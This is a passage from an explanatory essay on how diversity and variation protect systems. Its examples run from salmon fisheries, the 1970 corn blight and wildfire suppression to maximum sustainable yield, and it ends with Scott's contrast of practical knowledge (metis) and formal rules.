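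In May's examples, the arrangement of links greatly affected stability. Communities of 12 species with 15% of the possible links were practically never stable. When he divided the 12 species into three separate blocks of four, with 45% of the possible links inside each block, 35% of the communities were stable. Adding parts to a system usually adds connections too, and both affect whether the system becomes safer.

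### Salmon in Alaska and Idaho

Several hundred separate populations of sockeye salmon return every summer to spawn in the rivers and lakes around Bristol Bay, Alaska. Fishing boats catch fish from many of these populations at once, so for the fishery the populations work like the fields in the formula.

In *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species*, Schindler, Hilborn and colleagues (2010) used five decades of data to estimate the effect of this diversity. They found that yearly returns vary 2.2 times less than they would if the bay held one uniform population, and estimated that with a single population the fishery would have to close ten times as often.

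For a very large number of equal populations, the formula gives a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{r}$, so a 2.2-fold reduction corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.2. Ten populations with that correlation would already reduce the fluctuation about 1.9-fold. This calculation is rough because the salmon populations differ greatly in size, but it suggests that differences in how they fluctuate matter more than having hundreds of them.

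Variability 2.2 times higher can lead to ten times as many closures because closures happen only in very bad years, which become much more common as the distribution of returns widens. On a bell curve, the chance of a return at least two standard deviations below average is 2.3%. If the standard deviation is 2.2 times larger, the chance of an equally poor return is 18%.

*Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon* (Moore, McClure and colleagues, 2010) compared the threatened Chinook salmon of the Snake River basin in Oregon, Washington and Idaho with the Bristol Bay sockeye. Over 40 years, more than 90% of the Snake River populations became more synchronised, while the Bristol Bay populations showed no systematic change. During the same period, people released more hatchery fish into the Snake River basin and built more large dams there. A hatchery manager trying to produce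 as many young fish as possible could unintentionally make the populations more alike. But the study compared two river systems with different species and was not an experiment, and its data can't separate the effect of hatcheries from that of dams.

### The corn blight of 1970

The standard agricultural example of the danger of uniformity is southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease that swept through American maize in 1970. It shows that a crop can be diverse in most respects and still be vulnerable to a disease because its plants share a single trait.

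Most American farmers grew hybrid corn, which seed companies produce by crossing two inbred lines. Workers used to pull the pollen-carrying tassels off the seed-bearing plants by hand so that those plants couldn't pollinate themselves. In the 1940s researchers discovered corn with *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm*, which makes no useful pollen and needs no detasselling. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a plant inherits it from its mother. Breeders could therefore put the Texas cytoplasm into many lines while keeping the nuclear genes that gave each hybrid its yield and other traits.

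The cytoplasm saved a lot of wages, and its use spread during the 1960s. Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* puts its share at 85 to 90% of the corn grown in 1970. Bauer adds that breeders did not know it was susceptible to the blight when they adopted it, and that the blight had until then been a minor disease in the United States. Geneticists later traced the susceptibility to the same gene as the sterility that made the cytoplasm commercially useful.

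A new strain of the fungus, race T, appeared in scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa in 1969. Between late February and June 1970, it spread through Florida, Georgia, Alabama and Mississippi. Damp winds then carried enormous numbers of spores into the Corn Belt, and by late August the disease had reached Minnesota and Ontario. Some fields were almost a total loss. In field trials a few years later, blight that began before flowering cut the yield of susceptible corn by about 30%, and later infections by about 10 to 12%.

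Nationally, Bauer reports, farmers harvested about 700 million bushels less than the 4.8 billion forecast, a shortfall of around 15%. Some of that was due to drought, which was severe in parts of the western Corn Belt. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* says that the disease ravaged 25% of the nation's crop. If that means a quarter of the grain, it is hard to reconcile with the national yields:

| Year | Average yield (bushels per acre) | Conditions |
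|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 85.9 | Race T in scattered fields |
| 1970 | 72.4 | Epidemic, and drought in the west |
| 1971 | 88.1 | More resistant seed; cool, dry midsummer |
| 1972 | 97.0 | Resistant seed widely available |
| 1973 | 91.3 | No epidemic |
| 1974 | 71.9 | Bad weather, no epidemic |

The recovery was fast. Pataky (2020), a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, puts the lost yield at more than $1 billion, but notes that pathologists had identified the cause and a possible solution while the epidemic was still spreading. The solution was to return to seed with normal cytoplasm, which breeders still had because they needed fertile copies of each line to multiply the sterile ones. In 1971 supplies were short, and farmers in the states hit hardest by the blight planted more of the resistant seed than others did. Bauer attributes that year's record harvest mostly to the weather,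 since about 55% of the Corn Belt acreage he describes still had slight or mild infections. By 1972 enough normal seed was available, and the average yield was 10% higher than in any earlier year.

The 1970 maize blight may not have been a catastrophe. *Blight is right* (2012), a blog post on agricultural biodiversity, recounts how a sceptical reader showed a seminar audience about 70 years of American maize yields without the dates, and nobody could pick out 1970. The drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993 both did more damage, and the yield in 1974 was slightly lower than in 1970.

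The national average hides large regional differences, though. According to *mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012), yields in the southeast fell far below those expected from other years, while the northern and western parts of the Corn Belt had a normal or good year. Distance and dry weather gave the country some of the protection that different cytoplasms would otherwise have provided, but did little for farmers in southeastern states such as Georgia.

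By a rough calculation, more diversity would have cut the loss by more than half. If 87% of the crop was susceptible and blight caused the whole 15% shortfall, susceptible land lost about 17% of its crop on average. If only a third of the crop had carried the Texas cytoplasm, the same rate of loss on that land would have reduced the national harvest by about 6%. The fungus would probably also have spread more slowly with fewer hosts.

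Race T was devastating in 1970 because nearly every field of corn shared one weakness. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* disputes the usual view that breeders and seed companies blundered terribly. It describes the epidemic as an unlucky result of a sensible improvement in seed production, and notes that it lasted only one year. That is a fair defence of the breeders and companies, but the crop was fragile whether or not they could have foreseen the epidemic. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* compares the epidemic with a similar case, Victoria blight of oats, in which a related fungus exploited a gene that breeders had introduced less than 30 years before.

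### Modern wheat and maize

According to the National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993), the corn epidemic led a group of scientists to examine whether other major crops were vulnerable too. By then, farmers in poorer countries were adopting new high-yielding varieties of wheat and maize from international research centres. Critics expected these varieties to yield more on average but fail more often. If narrow optimisation generally makes systems fragile, that fragility should appear in these crops.

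Wheat and maize yields in developing countries mostly became more stable between 1970 and 2000. In *Changes in Yield Stability*, Gollin (2006) used national yield data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to calculate the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation over ten years divided by the average yield over the same years. For wheat it fell from 0.108 in 1970 to 0.055 in 2000. For maize it fell from 0.093 in 1970 to 0.056 in 1990, then rose to 0.073 in 2000. The maize results differed widely between regions. The coefficient halved in developing Asia but increased significantly in Latin America and the Near East.

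These measures are relative, so if yields double and their standard deviation rises by half, the coefficient falls by a quarter even though the swings in tonnes have grown. Steady growth also raises the coefficient, so the coefficient can fall just because growth slows. When Gollin measured deviations from the long-term trend instead, he found them roughly constant, so the more cautious reading is that yields rose a lot without becoming more erratic.

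The new varieties may not be the only reason yields became more stable. Irrigation and pesticides also protect a crop, and Gollin had too little data to assess pesticides. He compared wheat with oilseeds, which had received much less attention from breeders. In developing countries as a whole, oilseed yields became more variable while wheat yields became less so. Better roads, farmer education or weather should have affected both crops, which suggests that the cause was specific to wheat. The comparison was much less clear for maize. CIMMYT, the international maize and wheat centre, says that a fuller version of Gollin's study links the greater stability directly to the spread of modern varieties. CIMMYT bred many of those varieties, so it is not a neutral judge, but the wheat figures support its claim.

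The likely reason is that breeders did not select for yield alone. They put much of their effort into making crops resist disease and pests and tolerate poor conditions. They also kept releasing new varieties, so a farmer could replace one when a disease overcame it. So the general argument's first premise, that the measure leaves out something the system needs, was only partly true here.

National averages can still hide the failure of a village's only variety, and thirty years without a major epidemic don't rule out a future one. So the data are stronger evidence against the critics' claims about ordinary fluctuation than against their claims about rare disasters.

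The evidence that diversity protects harvests is clearer for different crops than for varieties of one crop. Renard and Tilman (2019), in *National food production stabilized by crop diversity*, analysed five decades of data on 176 crops in 91 countries. Countries with a greater effective diversity of crops had steadier total harvests and far fewer years of sharp loss. The relationship held after they controlled for irrigation, fertiliser, rainfall and temperature. Countries don't choose their crops at random, so other differences between them may explain some of the relationship. But wheat, potatoes and beans share few diseases, so this is roughly the result we would expect from the formula.

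### What diversity costs

Ecologists who report that diversity raises output often compare a mixture with the average of its species grown alone. Sasaki and colleagues express their effects relative to that average. A farmer would want to compare the mixture with the best single species. Suppose one grass yields 10 tonnes alone, another yields 4, and an even mixture yields 8. The mixture yields 14% more than the average of 7 but 20% less than the better grass. The long-term forest plots that compared pure spruce with mixtures gave a similar result on many sites.

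In natural grasslands, the effect of diversity on productivity seems to depend on the quality of the land. *Global evidence of positive biodiversity effects on spatial ecosystem stability* draws on 30 sites in 19 countries, where more diverse vegetation was more productive on poor land and less productive on good land. Experimenters tend to avoid very poor and very good sites, which may be why sown plots have so often shown a benefit from diversity. *Combining field experiments and predictive models* explains that a mixture on intensively managed pasture can produce less when a competitive species crowds out a higher-yielding one.

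Suppose a farmer has one variety that yields 10 on average and nine that yield 8, each with a standard deviation of 20%. Planting all ten equally instead of only the best reduces the average yield to 8.2, a loss of 18%. If the varieties' yields vary independently, the standard deviation falls to about 6%, and a farmer who can't survive a bad year might accept the lower average. If the yields have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation falls only to about 19%, so the farmer gets little protection in return for the same loss.

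Some diversity is much cheaper. After 1970, seed companies returned to normal cytoplasm and had to pay workers to remove the tassels again, but the 1972 harvest shows no sign that farmers lost any grain by the change. The companies could have kept a third of the crop on normal cytoplasm all along by paying the extra wages. Before 1969, however, breeders would have had to guess that, of everything the hybrids shared, cytoplasm was what they needed to vary.

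## Fluctuation over time: how keeping output steady can weaken a system

American maize was vulnerable in 1970 because its plants varied too little. Managers can also remove a system's variation over time. Holling (1981) compared two attempts to do this in forests, the control of wildfire and the control of the spruce budworm, whose outbreaks had kept spruce and birch growing among the fir. Both worked in the short term, making fires less likely and preventing the sudden death of fir over large areas. But both left the forests highly vulnerable to fires or outbreaks more extensive and costly than any before.

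Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, turned this pattern into a general theory. They define the "pathology" as a loss of resilience when management narrows a system's natural range of variation. In their account, the early success of control contributes to this loss. An agency that has eliminated fires or floods loses sight of its original purpose, drops research and monitoring, and concentrates on making control more efficient. Meanwhile, people invest as though the control will last, come to depend on it and demand more. The ecosystem can then weaken without anyone noticing.

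The investment can do harm even if nature doesn't change. Once dams and dikes hold back ordinary floods, more people settle in the fertile valley below. A flood that overwhelms the dikes may be no larger than it would have been a century earlier, but it destroys far more. Keeping houses out of the valley would prevent most of this added damage. It wouldn't make a forest full of dead wood any less flammable, because there the fire itself has become worse.

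### Four paths from control to failure

Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, develops a more exact version of this account from Holling and Meffe, Scott's *Seeing Like a State* and James Acheson's review of failures in resource management. He separates four causal paths so that researchers can check each on its own. The right-hand column of the table lists what they might look for.

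| Path | What happens | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling conditions | A strong central authority, weak local users and confident experts adopt a simple technical fix | Such fixes are rarer where local users have a say |
| Panacea | The authority applies one remedy everywhere, including places it doesn't suit | Trouble in the unsuitable places, even in calm years |
| Suppression | Control removes variation or functions that the system depended on | Early success, then heavy losses from disturbances the system used to withstand |
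| Lock-in | Investment and habit make the policy costly to abandon | Each failure leads to more of the same control |

German spruce shows why the separation is useful. Evans thought the lowland stands in Saxony declined because foresters had planted spruce on unsuitable sites, which would be the panacea path. Plochmann thought spruce gradually wore out soil that broadleaf trees had built up, which would be suppression. Cox himself cites the nest boxes and imported ant colonies as an example of lock-in, because the foresters treated the symptoms while still planting a single species.

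Cox also notes an objection to the suppression path, which is that managing for one goal may preserve everything that goal depends on. Much of the US Endangered Species Act relies on this idea, since protecting one animal can mean protecting the habitat that many others need. Ecologists still argue about how well this approach works.

He also does not think that handing control to local people or private firms is a reliable cure. Communities that know their land well can also choose technical fixes that treat only symptoms, and large companies simplify what they manage much as states do. Any form of government involves some control, so he thinks the useful question is how much to use and what kind.

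### A lake, a fishery and a rangeland

Suppressing fluctuations in real ecosystems to test the effects could make some of them collapse. In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) instead used computer models of a lake, a fishery and a rangeland, each of which can tip from a good state into a bad one. They compared what happened with and without a manager who smooths short-term fluctuations.

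The lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. The water is safely clear while the phosphorus load, the amount entering the lake, stays below 1.47 grams per square metre a year. Above 1.84 the lake settles into a turbid state with algal blooms. In between, phosphorus cycles between the sediment and the water.

The simulated manager runs a sewage plant and makes small, brief changes to its discharge to offset recent shocks. This damps fluctuations in water quality that last less than about six years, but amplifies slower ones. The lake then spends less time clear and reaches its tipping point at lower phosphorus loads than without the smoothing.

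A much simpler example shows how smoothing can have this effect. Suppose the load departs from its average by an unpredictable amount $e_t$ each year, with variance $\sigma^2$ and no link between years. The manager can't prevent the surprise, but avoids an abrupt return to normal by letting 60% of it carry over into the next year. The departure is now

$$x_t = e_t + 0.6\,e_{t-1}.$$

The variance of the change from one year to the next falls from $2\sigma^2$ to $1.52\sigma^2$, so the typical change is 13% smaller. But high years now tend to follow high years. The variance of a ten-year total rises from $10\sigma^2$ to $24.4\sigma^2$, so the total typically departs from its average by 56% more. Sediment stores phosphorus for years, so a run of high years can do more harm than one very high year followed by a low one.

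A theorem called Bode's law makes this kind of trade-off unavoidable in linear systems, but no equally complete theorem exists for nonlinear systems such as lakes. The trade-off also depends on the manager reacting only after each surprise. A tank at the plant that held back part of a surge and released it the following year would reduce the yearly jumps without making the ten-year total more variable.

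The fishery model has two versions. In one, the manager smooths the environmental shocks that reach the fish, which Carpenter and colleagues admit is impossible in many real ecosystems. In the other, the manager adjusts the catch to keep it steady, which is much more realistic. In both versions, smoothing makes the population collapse at a lower harvest rate. The second result is harder to interpret because steadying the catch also raised the average catch slightly, and heavier fishing can itself cause collapse.

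In the rangeland model, the manager keeps the supply of grass steady by controlling woody plants with fire, cutting or herbicide. This smoothing makes the grass give way to woodland at a lower cattle density than it would otherwise. When the manager instead damps the slow fluctuations and tolerates larger quick ones, grass stays plentiful at every cattle density simulated. Ranchers might refuse that policy because it makes next year's grass harder to predict.

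Carpenter and colleagues name four ways in which smoothing can make an ecosystem fragile. The first is that it moves the thresholds at which the system tips, and this is the only one that the simulations demonstrate. They support the other three with arguments and earlier research:

- Managers *lose information*. If a lake's phosphorus hardly varies, nobody learns how the lake behaves when phosphorus is high.
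- Smoothing *masks warnings*. As in Bouchaud's equation, fluctuations grow when the pull back to equilibrium weakens. A manager who suppresses the fluctuations suppresses this sign of trouble too.
- The system *loses its tolerance* of stress, because moderate shocks favour hardy organisms and a steady environment does not.

The models show that smoothing can weaken a system that has a tipping point, but not how many real systems have one or how often real managers smooth this way. In a system without a tipping point, slower fluctuations might be only a nuisance.

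### Putting out the mild fires

The United States has suppressed fires in its forests for about a century. In 1910 a fire along the border of Montana and Idaho burned more than three million acres in 36 hours and killed at least 85 people. The US Forest Service later adopted the "10 a.m. rule", which required crews to put out any new fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported. KPBS's *What is the 10 a.m. rule?* (2026) dates the rule to 1933, while Colorado Politics' *Firefighters' deaths prompt debate over 100% suppression wildfire strategy* (2026) dates it to 1935. The agency relaxed the rule in 1971 and dropped it in 1978. By then dead wood and dense undergrowth had built up in many forests. KPBS quotes the Forest Service scientist David Calkin, who says suppression succeeds 95 to 98% of the time and argues that the fires that escape are inevitably the intense, fast-moving ones.

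*Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) names two separate effects of putting out fires. In the *suppression paradox*, putting out a fire today leaves fuel that makes later fires harder to put out. In the *suppression bias*, which needs no build-up of fuel, the fires that remain are mostly extreme because crews can stop mild fires but not extreme ones.

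To isolate the bias, Kreider and colleagues simulated millions of fires. They ran each fire from identical starting conditions under five policies, ranging from no suppression to the most that ground crews could achieve. On average, maximum suppression more than doubled the share of each fire that burned at high severity. It raised average severity as much as 102 years of climate change would under high emissions and no suppression. Under maximum suppression, the largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% when nobody fought the fires.

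Suppression still reduced the total area burned in the model, so part of the increase in severity comes from removing mild fires from the average. Suppose ten fires would each burn 100 hectares, two severely and eight mildly, and crews put out seven of the mild ones before they spread. The severe share of the burned area rises from 20% to 67%, although severe fire still covers 200 hectares. The forest loses 700 hectares of mild fire, which would have cleared fuel and helped species that depend on fire. But earlier fires don't affect later ones in the model, so it leaves out the build-up of fuel. It therefore can't show that putting out mild fires increases the area that later burns severely, which the claim about resilience requires.

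Evidence from real forests is mixed. *Fire lines adjacent to aspen are unlikely to hold* says that fuel has built up particularly in forests where fires used to be frequent and mild. It also cites a finding that the dryness of the air explained 56% of the variation in burned area across the western United States from 1984 to 2020, so suppression is far from the whole explanation. The best evidence that fuel matters is a 2024 analysis of many studies, which reportedly found that clearing fuel made later wildfires roughly 62 to 72% less severe. The result is cited in Breakthrough Journal's *Trump’s Reorganization Adds to Perfect Storm of Wildfire Risk* (2026), which argues for more clearing.

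In giant sequoia groves, however, severe fire seems to have been more common before suppression began. *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem* estimates that, at the average rate since 1910, severe fire would take 680 years to burn an area equal to all the groves combined. Estimates for earlier centuries range from 232 to 473 years. An average over 115 years could hide a recent increase, but it is evidence against the idea that suppression has made severe fire more common everywhere.

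Some modelling results also support suppression. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* reports that strong, active firefighting reduced the burned area by up to about 89% in a simulation of Mediterranean landscapes. Long-term monitoring might settle some of these disagreements, but *Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity* notes that it is still rare. Comparisons are hard because almost no flammable landscape has gone entirely without suppression.

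The United States has returned to something close to the old policy. In April 2026 the heads of the Agriculture and Interior departments told their agencies to use "full suppression", according to *Wildfire veterans fear federal tactics, extreme fires could put crews at risk* (The Daily World, 2026). Vicki Christiansen, who led the Forest Service until 2021, blames the present crisis on drought, climate change and the vegetation left by decades of aggressive suppression. The Forest Service replies that attacking fires early is the most effective way to keep them from becoming long, complex incidents that put crews at greater risk (*This year's deadly fire season has slowed down*, Utah Public Radio, 2026). The new policy leaves some discretion to firefighters, who will decide when a fire may burn instead of the agencies that manage the land, according to *Trump's fire chief defends crackdown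 on letting wildfires burn* (Richards, 2026).

This only partly resembles Cox's lock-in path. The Forest Service did give up the 10 a.m. rule, and the Associated Press' *'Full suppression'* (2026) describes the new policy as a sharp reversal of a decades-long trend towards using fire to manage land. Dependence on suppression may still be growing, because every house built in a flammable place makes it harder to let a nearby fire burn. The argument for attacking a small fire on a dry, windy day can also be sound, even if repeating that decision for fifty years leaves the forest worse off.

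### Fishing for the largest steady catch

Fisheries managers have long used a formula for the largest catch that a stock can sustain. As Pauly and Froese (2020), in *MSY needs no epitaph*, explain, the biologist M. B. Schaefer put it on a sound footing in 1954. Let $B$ be the weight of fish in the stock, $B_0$ its weight without fishing and $r$ its natural rate of growth. The stock's yearly surplus, which boats can take without shrinking it, is

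$$Y = rB\left(1-\frac{B}{B_0}\right).$$

The surplus is small when there are few fish to breed or when the stock is close to its unfished size. It peaks at $rB_0/4$, when the stock is half its unfished size. This peak is the *maximum sustainable yield*, or MSY.

Suppose managers set a fixed quota equal to MSY. The stock then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dB}{dt}=rB\left(1-\frac{B}{B_0}\right)-\frac{rB_0}{4}=-\frac{r}{B_0}\left(B-\frac{B_0}{2}\right)^2 ,$$

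which is never positive. If one poor year takes the stock below half its unfished size, the fixed catch exceeds the surplus every year afterwards and the fish eventually run out. If boats instead take a fixed fraction $r/2$ of whatever fish are there, the stock returns to half its unfished size from any level above zero. Both rules give the same catch in the long run when nothing goes wrong. The steady one is fragile because the fishing doesn't ease off after a bad year.

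A slightly smaller fixed quota gives the stock much more room:

| Fixed quota, as a share of MSY | Stock settles at (share of unfished size) | Stock collapses if it falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 66% | 34% |
| 75% | 75% | 25% |

Larkin (1977), in *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield*, declared the concept dead. Many fisheries scientists came to regard it as outdated, and ecologists complained that it considers one species at a time. It also assumes that conditions stay constant. The FAO explains that models of this kind treat a fish population as a black box in which a given amount of fishing eventually produces the same catch every year.

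Pauly and Froese think that Larkin's epitaph was premature and that people had misused the formula. Managers who succeed in aiming exactly at MSY have a 50% chance of finding the stock below the size that produces it. Pauly and Froese would treat MSY as a limit and keep important stocks near 60% of their unfished size. By Schaefer's formula, the catch would then be only 4% below the maximum. On this view, the fault lay more in trying to catch the last few per cent than in aiming for a single number.

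The collapse of the northern cod stock off Newfoundland made many people doubt the approach, but its main lesson may be about counting fish. Canada's fisheries minister, John Crosbie, blamed overestimates of the stock, foreign overfishing and ecological changes. McGlade and van den Hove add, in *Ecosystems and managing the dynamics of change*, that officials treated distinct cod populations with different migrations as a single stock, and that this may have contributed to the overestimate. McGlade had worked as a scientist in the Canadian fisheries department, so this is partly an insider's account.

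If officials believe there are twice as many fish as there are, a quota meant to take 20% of them takes 40%. Catches that large could make even a resilient stock collapse. To show that management had also made the cod less resilient, one would need evidence that the cod could no longer withstand a rate of fishing they had once survived, or that they recovered more slowly than before. Managing several populations as one could have made the cod less resilient if boats wiped out some populations while the total still looked healthy.

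Cod in the Barents Sea, off Norway, also collapsed. The Norwegian government stopped the fishing and paid for more research, and three years later the spawning stock was larger than it had been for 25 years. This recovery shows that a cod stock can sometimes rebound quickly when fishing stops soon enough, but because the two seas differ, it doesn't prove that an earlier halt would have saved the Canadian cod.

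### Why vaccination is different

Removing fluctuations can be beneficial, as when vaccination prevents epidemics. Holling and Meffe don't claim that it always makes a system fragile, and they count hygiene, medicine, safe houses and stored food among the forms of control that do people good. They argue that control works on problems that are well defined, fairly simple and roughly linear, but causes trouble in a complex natural world that people understand poorly. However, epidemics are also complex and nonlinear, and vaccination still works against many of them.

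It seems better to look at what builds up while the control is working. Putting out a fire leaves the fuel in place. Isolation is similar, because it leaves people without immunity. Vaccination gives them immunity without the disease, so it is more like a *prescribed burn*, a mild fire that foresters light to reduce the fuel. Suppose a town of 100,000 people has 1,000 births a year and keeps measles out for twenty years by turning visitors away. It will then have about 20,000 young people with no immunity, and one infected visitor could start a large epidemic. If the town had vaccinated its children, very few of them would be at risk.

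Vaccination creates some dependence, since people without immunity accumulate if it stops while the disease still circulates elsewhere. Smallpox was an exception because routine vaccination could safely end once the campaign had eliminated the disease, which isn't possible with lightning or drought.

Kreider and colleagues compare putting out every fire to prescribing too many antibiotics, which kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones. Stored grain, by contrast, steadies a family's meals without changing anything in the field. It carries little hidden risk as long as the family doesn't come to rely on more grain than it has.

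Holling and Meffe's "Golden Rule" is that managers should keep "critical types and ranges of natural variation", but it doesn't specify which types are critical. In a dry forest that used to burn often, mild fire is a good candidate, because it clears fuel that would otherwise feed a severe fire. Kreider and colleagues also simulated a policy of letting mild fires spread and concentrating on the more intense ones that crews could still stop. The share of each fire that burned at high severity was about 17% lower than with no suppression. They warn that such a policy would not always be safe or practical, and that people living nearby would probably experience light smoke more often.

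## Practical knowledge and how standard rules displace it

A crew that lets a mild fire burn has to judge the wind, the slope and the undergrowth on that day. The 10 a.m. rule made this judgement unnecessary, and a fire service that follows such a rule for decades may end up with few people who have ever made such a judgement. A system can lose skill much as it loses spare stock or a species of tree, but the loss is harder to notice because nobody counted the skill. Scott thinks that official plans always depend on this kind of practical knowledge, which planners tend to ignore and often suppress.

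### Metis and techne

Scott calls this knowledge *metis*, an ancient Greek word usually translated as "cunning". Odysseus was famous for it, and used it to outwit the Cyclops but also to repair his ship and keep his crew together. Scott applies the word to the practical skills people use to respond to constantly changing surroundings. These skills are most useful in situations that are similar but never identical.

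For example, when a large ship approaches a major port, the captain normally hands control to a local pilot. The captain knows how to navigate in general, but the pilot knows this harbour's currents, shifting sandbars and how the wind comes off its headlands. Captains and marine insurers agree that this local knowledge should take precedence over the captain's general knowledge here, even though much of it would be useless in another port.

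According to legend, a Native American named Squanto told European settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. An almanac might recommend 20 May instead. A date that suits southern Connecticut is wrong for Vermont, and a publisher who fears blame for a ruined crop will probably choose a late one, which wastes growing time. Oak leaves grow in response to the local spring, so watching them gives a suitable date for each place and year. Scott suspects that the settlers heard only part of Squanto's advice, since a careful planter would have waited for other signs of spring too.

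Scott contrasts metis with *techne*, knowledge that people can set out completely in explicit rules and teach from a book. Its rules hold everywhere, and anyone can check them step by step. Techne works best when an activity has a single measurable goal, specified in advance, such as growing the most bushels at the lowest cost per acre. For example, the mathematician Adolphe Quetelet calculated that the lilacs in Brussels bloomed once the squares of the daily temperatures since the last frost added up to a certain total. The formula was probably accurate, but looking at the buds would be more useful to a gardener.

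Most work uses both standard rules and practical knowledge. A syrup maker can tell when maple sap is ready by using a thermometer or by watching for the small bubbles that form just before it boils over. The thermometer is easier to explain to a beginner, but a maker who has already let a pan boil over will find it easier to go by the bubbles.

### Four related ideas

Four twentieth-century writers drew similar distinctions, which people often treat as the same. The writers differ on whether a person who has practical knowledge could write it down.

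Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid one every rule and maxim he can think of. The pupil can recite them all but may still play badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position in front of him. Another maxim about when to use the others won't help, since he would have to apply that one intelligently too. If every intelligent act required someone first to consult a rule intelligently, nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that skill lies in how a person acts, and that rules mostly help learners, as "banisters for toddlers". He still held that someone could always, in principle, state why a skilled person tends to succeed.

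In *Tacit Knowing*, Michael Polanyi (1962) describes things that people know but can't put into words. A cyclist keeps her balance through many small muscular acts while attending to the ride as a whole. If she attended only to her muscles, she would wobble or stop. Polanyi also cites experiments in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain syllables. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but when asked to identify them, they named the wrong ones.

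An outside observer may still be able to find out what the skilled person can't report. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill and that this may help in training. But he argued that even with instruction, the pupil has to discover how to coordinate the movements.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) described a more ordinary kind of knowledge, such as that of a shipper who earns a living by filling half-empty steamers or an estate agent who knows which opportunities are open this week. Such facts are easy to write down, but they are spread among thousands of people and soon go out of date. Statistics don't solve this problem, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may determine which decision is right. Hayek therefore wanted to leave such decisions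 to the "man on the spot", who would learn what he needed to know about the rest of the economy from prices.

The knowledge Hayek described is not always so easy to write down, though. In a 1952 passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 3803* (2022), he allowed that a merchant's special knowledge may partly be a technique for finding out the circumstances. Such a technique could be as hard to put into words as how to ride a bicycle.

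The political philosopher Michael Oakeshott separated technical knowledge, which can be written down in a book, from practical knowledge, which exists only in use. In a passage Scott quotes, he calls the rules of a craft "mere abridgements of the activity itself" and says that someone could master them all and still be unable to do the work. This is close to Ryle's view, but Oakeshott was defending tradition, which he described as fluid and always changing. Scott adopts Oakeshott's point about rules but disagrees with his politics, arguing that conservatives like Oakeshott miss how often people have good reason to despise their past.

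| Idea | Example | Can the person who has it write it down? | Why a head office lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metis (Scott) | Piloting ships in one harbour | Partly, as rules of thumb | It is local and comes from practice |
| Knowing how (Ryle) | Playing chess well | The maxims, yes | Learning the maxims doesn't give someone the skill |
| Tacit knowledge (Polanyi) | Balancing on a bicycle | Not fully | The cyclist can't report it |
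| Knowledge of time and place (Hayek) | Space on a half-empty steamer | Often | Many people hold small pieces that soon go out of date |
| Practical knowledge (Oakeshott) | Cooking | Only in abridged form | A recipe contains little of what the cook knows |

These differences affect how an organisation should preserve the knowledge. A shipping company could collect news of empty holds by telephone, but it would have to go on training pilots because they couldn't pass on their feel for a current that way.

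### How unwritten work supports a measured system

Scott's argument can apply to any organisation that works by written rules and recorded results:

1. The rules don't settle what to do in every case.
2. Workers fill the gap with judgement and small departures from the rules.
3. The results are good, and managers credit the rules.
4. Managers tighten the rules and remove the discretion that had made them work.

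Scott describes a study of two East German factories shortly before the Berlin Wall came down. Each had old machinery and too few spare parts, but had to meet a production quota on which bonuses depended. Two employees of modest rank kept each factory going. One improvised repairs and stretched raw materials. The other drove around the country in a small car, bartering soap powder, good wine and other items for missing parts. Neither role appeared in the official table of organisation. A planner in Berlin who saw only that the factory had met its quota could easily have concluded that the plan was working.

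Managers in capitalist factories can also misjudge skill. The sociologist Ken Kusterer studied machine operators in apparently de-skilled jobs. He found that they had developed skills that production needed and that no novice could have learned from instructions. One operator, whose job the company classed as "unskilled", compared his machines to old cars with their own quirks, such as pulling to one side or starting only with a certain touch on the pedal.

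Ryle's chess player partly supports the first step of the argument. The example shows that applying a rule takes know-how, but not that this know-how is rare or takes years to learn. Reading a thermometer also takes know-how, and nearly everyone has it. How much a particular organisation depends on experienced judgement is therefore a factual question, and comparing sites may not answer it. If every factory has experienced operators, no factory's records will show what happens without them.

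Philosophers still disagree about whether Ryle's distinction is sound. "Intellectualists", whose view Cath (2008) examines in a doctoral thesis, hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Ryle's regress argument may not refute them, because it is directed at a theory of how people act intelligently. Someone could deny that a pilot consults a list of facts before turning the wheel and still think that his skill consists of knowing facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, much of the recent debate misuses or misunderstands Ryle. Little of this matters to an organisation deciding whether it can do without pilots, because even if the intellectualists are right, a newcomer who has memorised the harbour manual may still be unable to bring in a ship.

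### Work-to-rule strikes

Trade unions have long exploited the fact that following the rules is not enough to get work done efficiently. In a work-to-rule strike, employees keep working but obey every regulation to the letter and do nothing outside their job descriptions, which slows work drastically. During a long dispute at Caterpillar, the American maker of heavy equipment, workers gave up the faster methods they had devised and went back to the procedures the engineers had specified. Scott says they knew this would slow production and lower quality.

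Such strikes are good evidence that the official procedures don't describe how people do the work. They also suggest that workers' departures from those procedures raise output on an ordinary day. Scott concludes more broadly that formal order always depends to a considerable degree on informal practice, but the strikes alone don't establish that.

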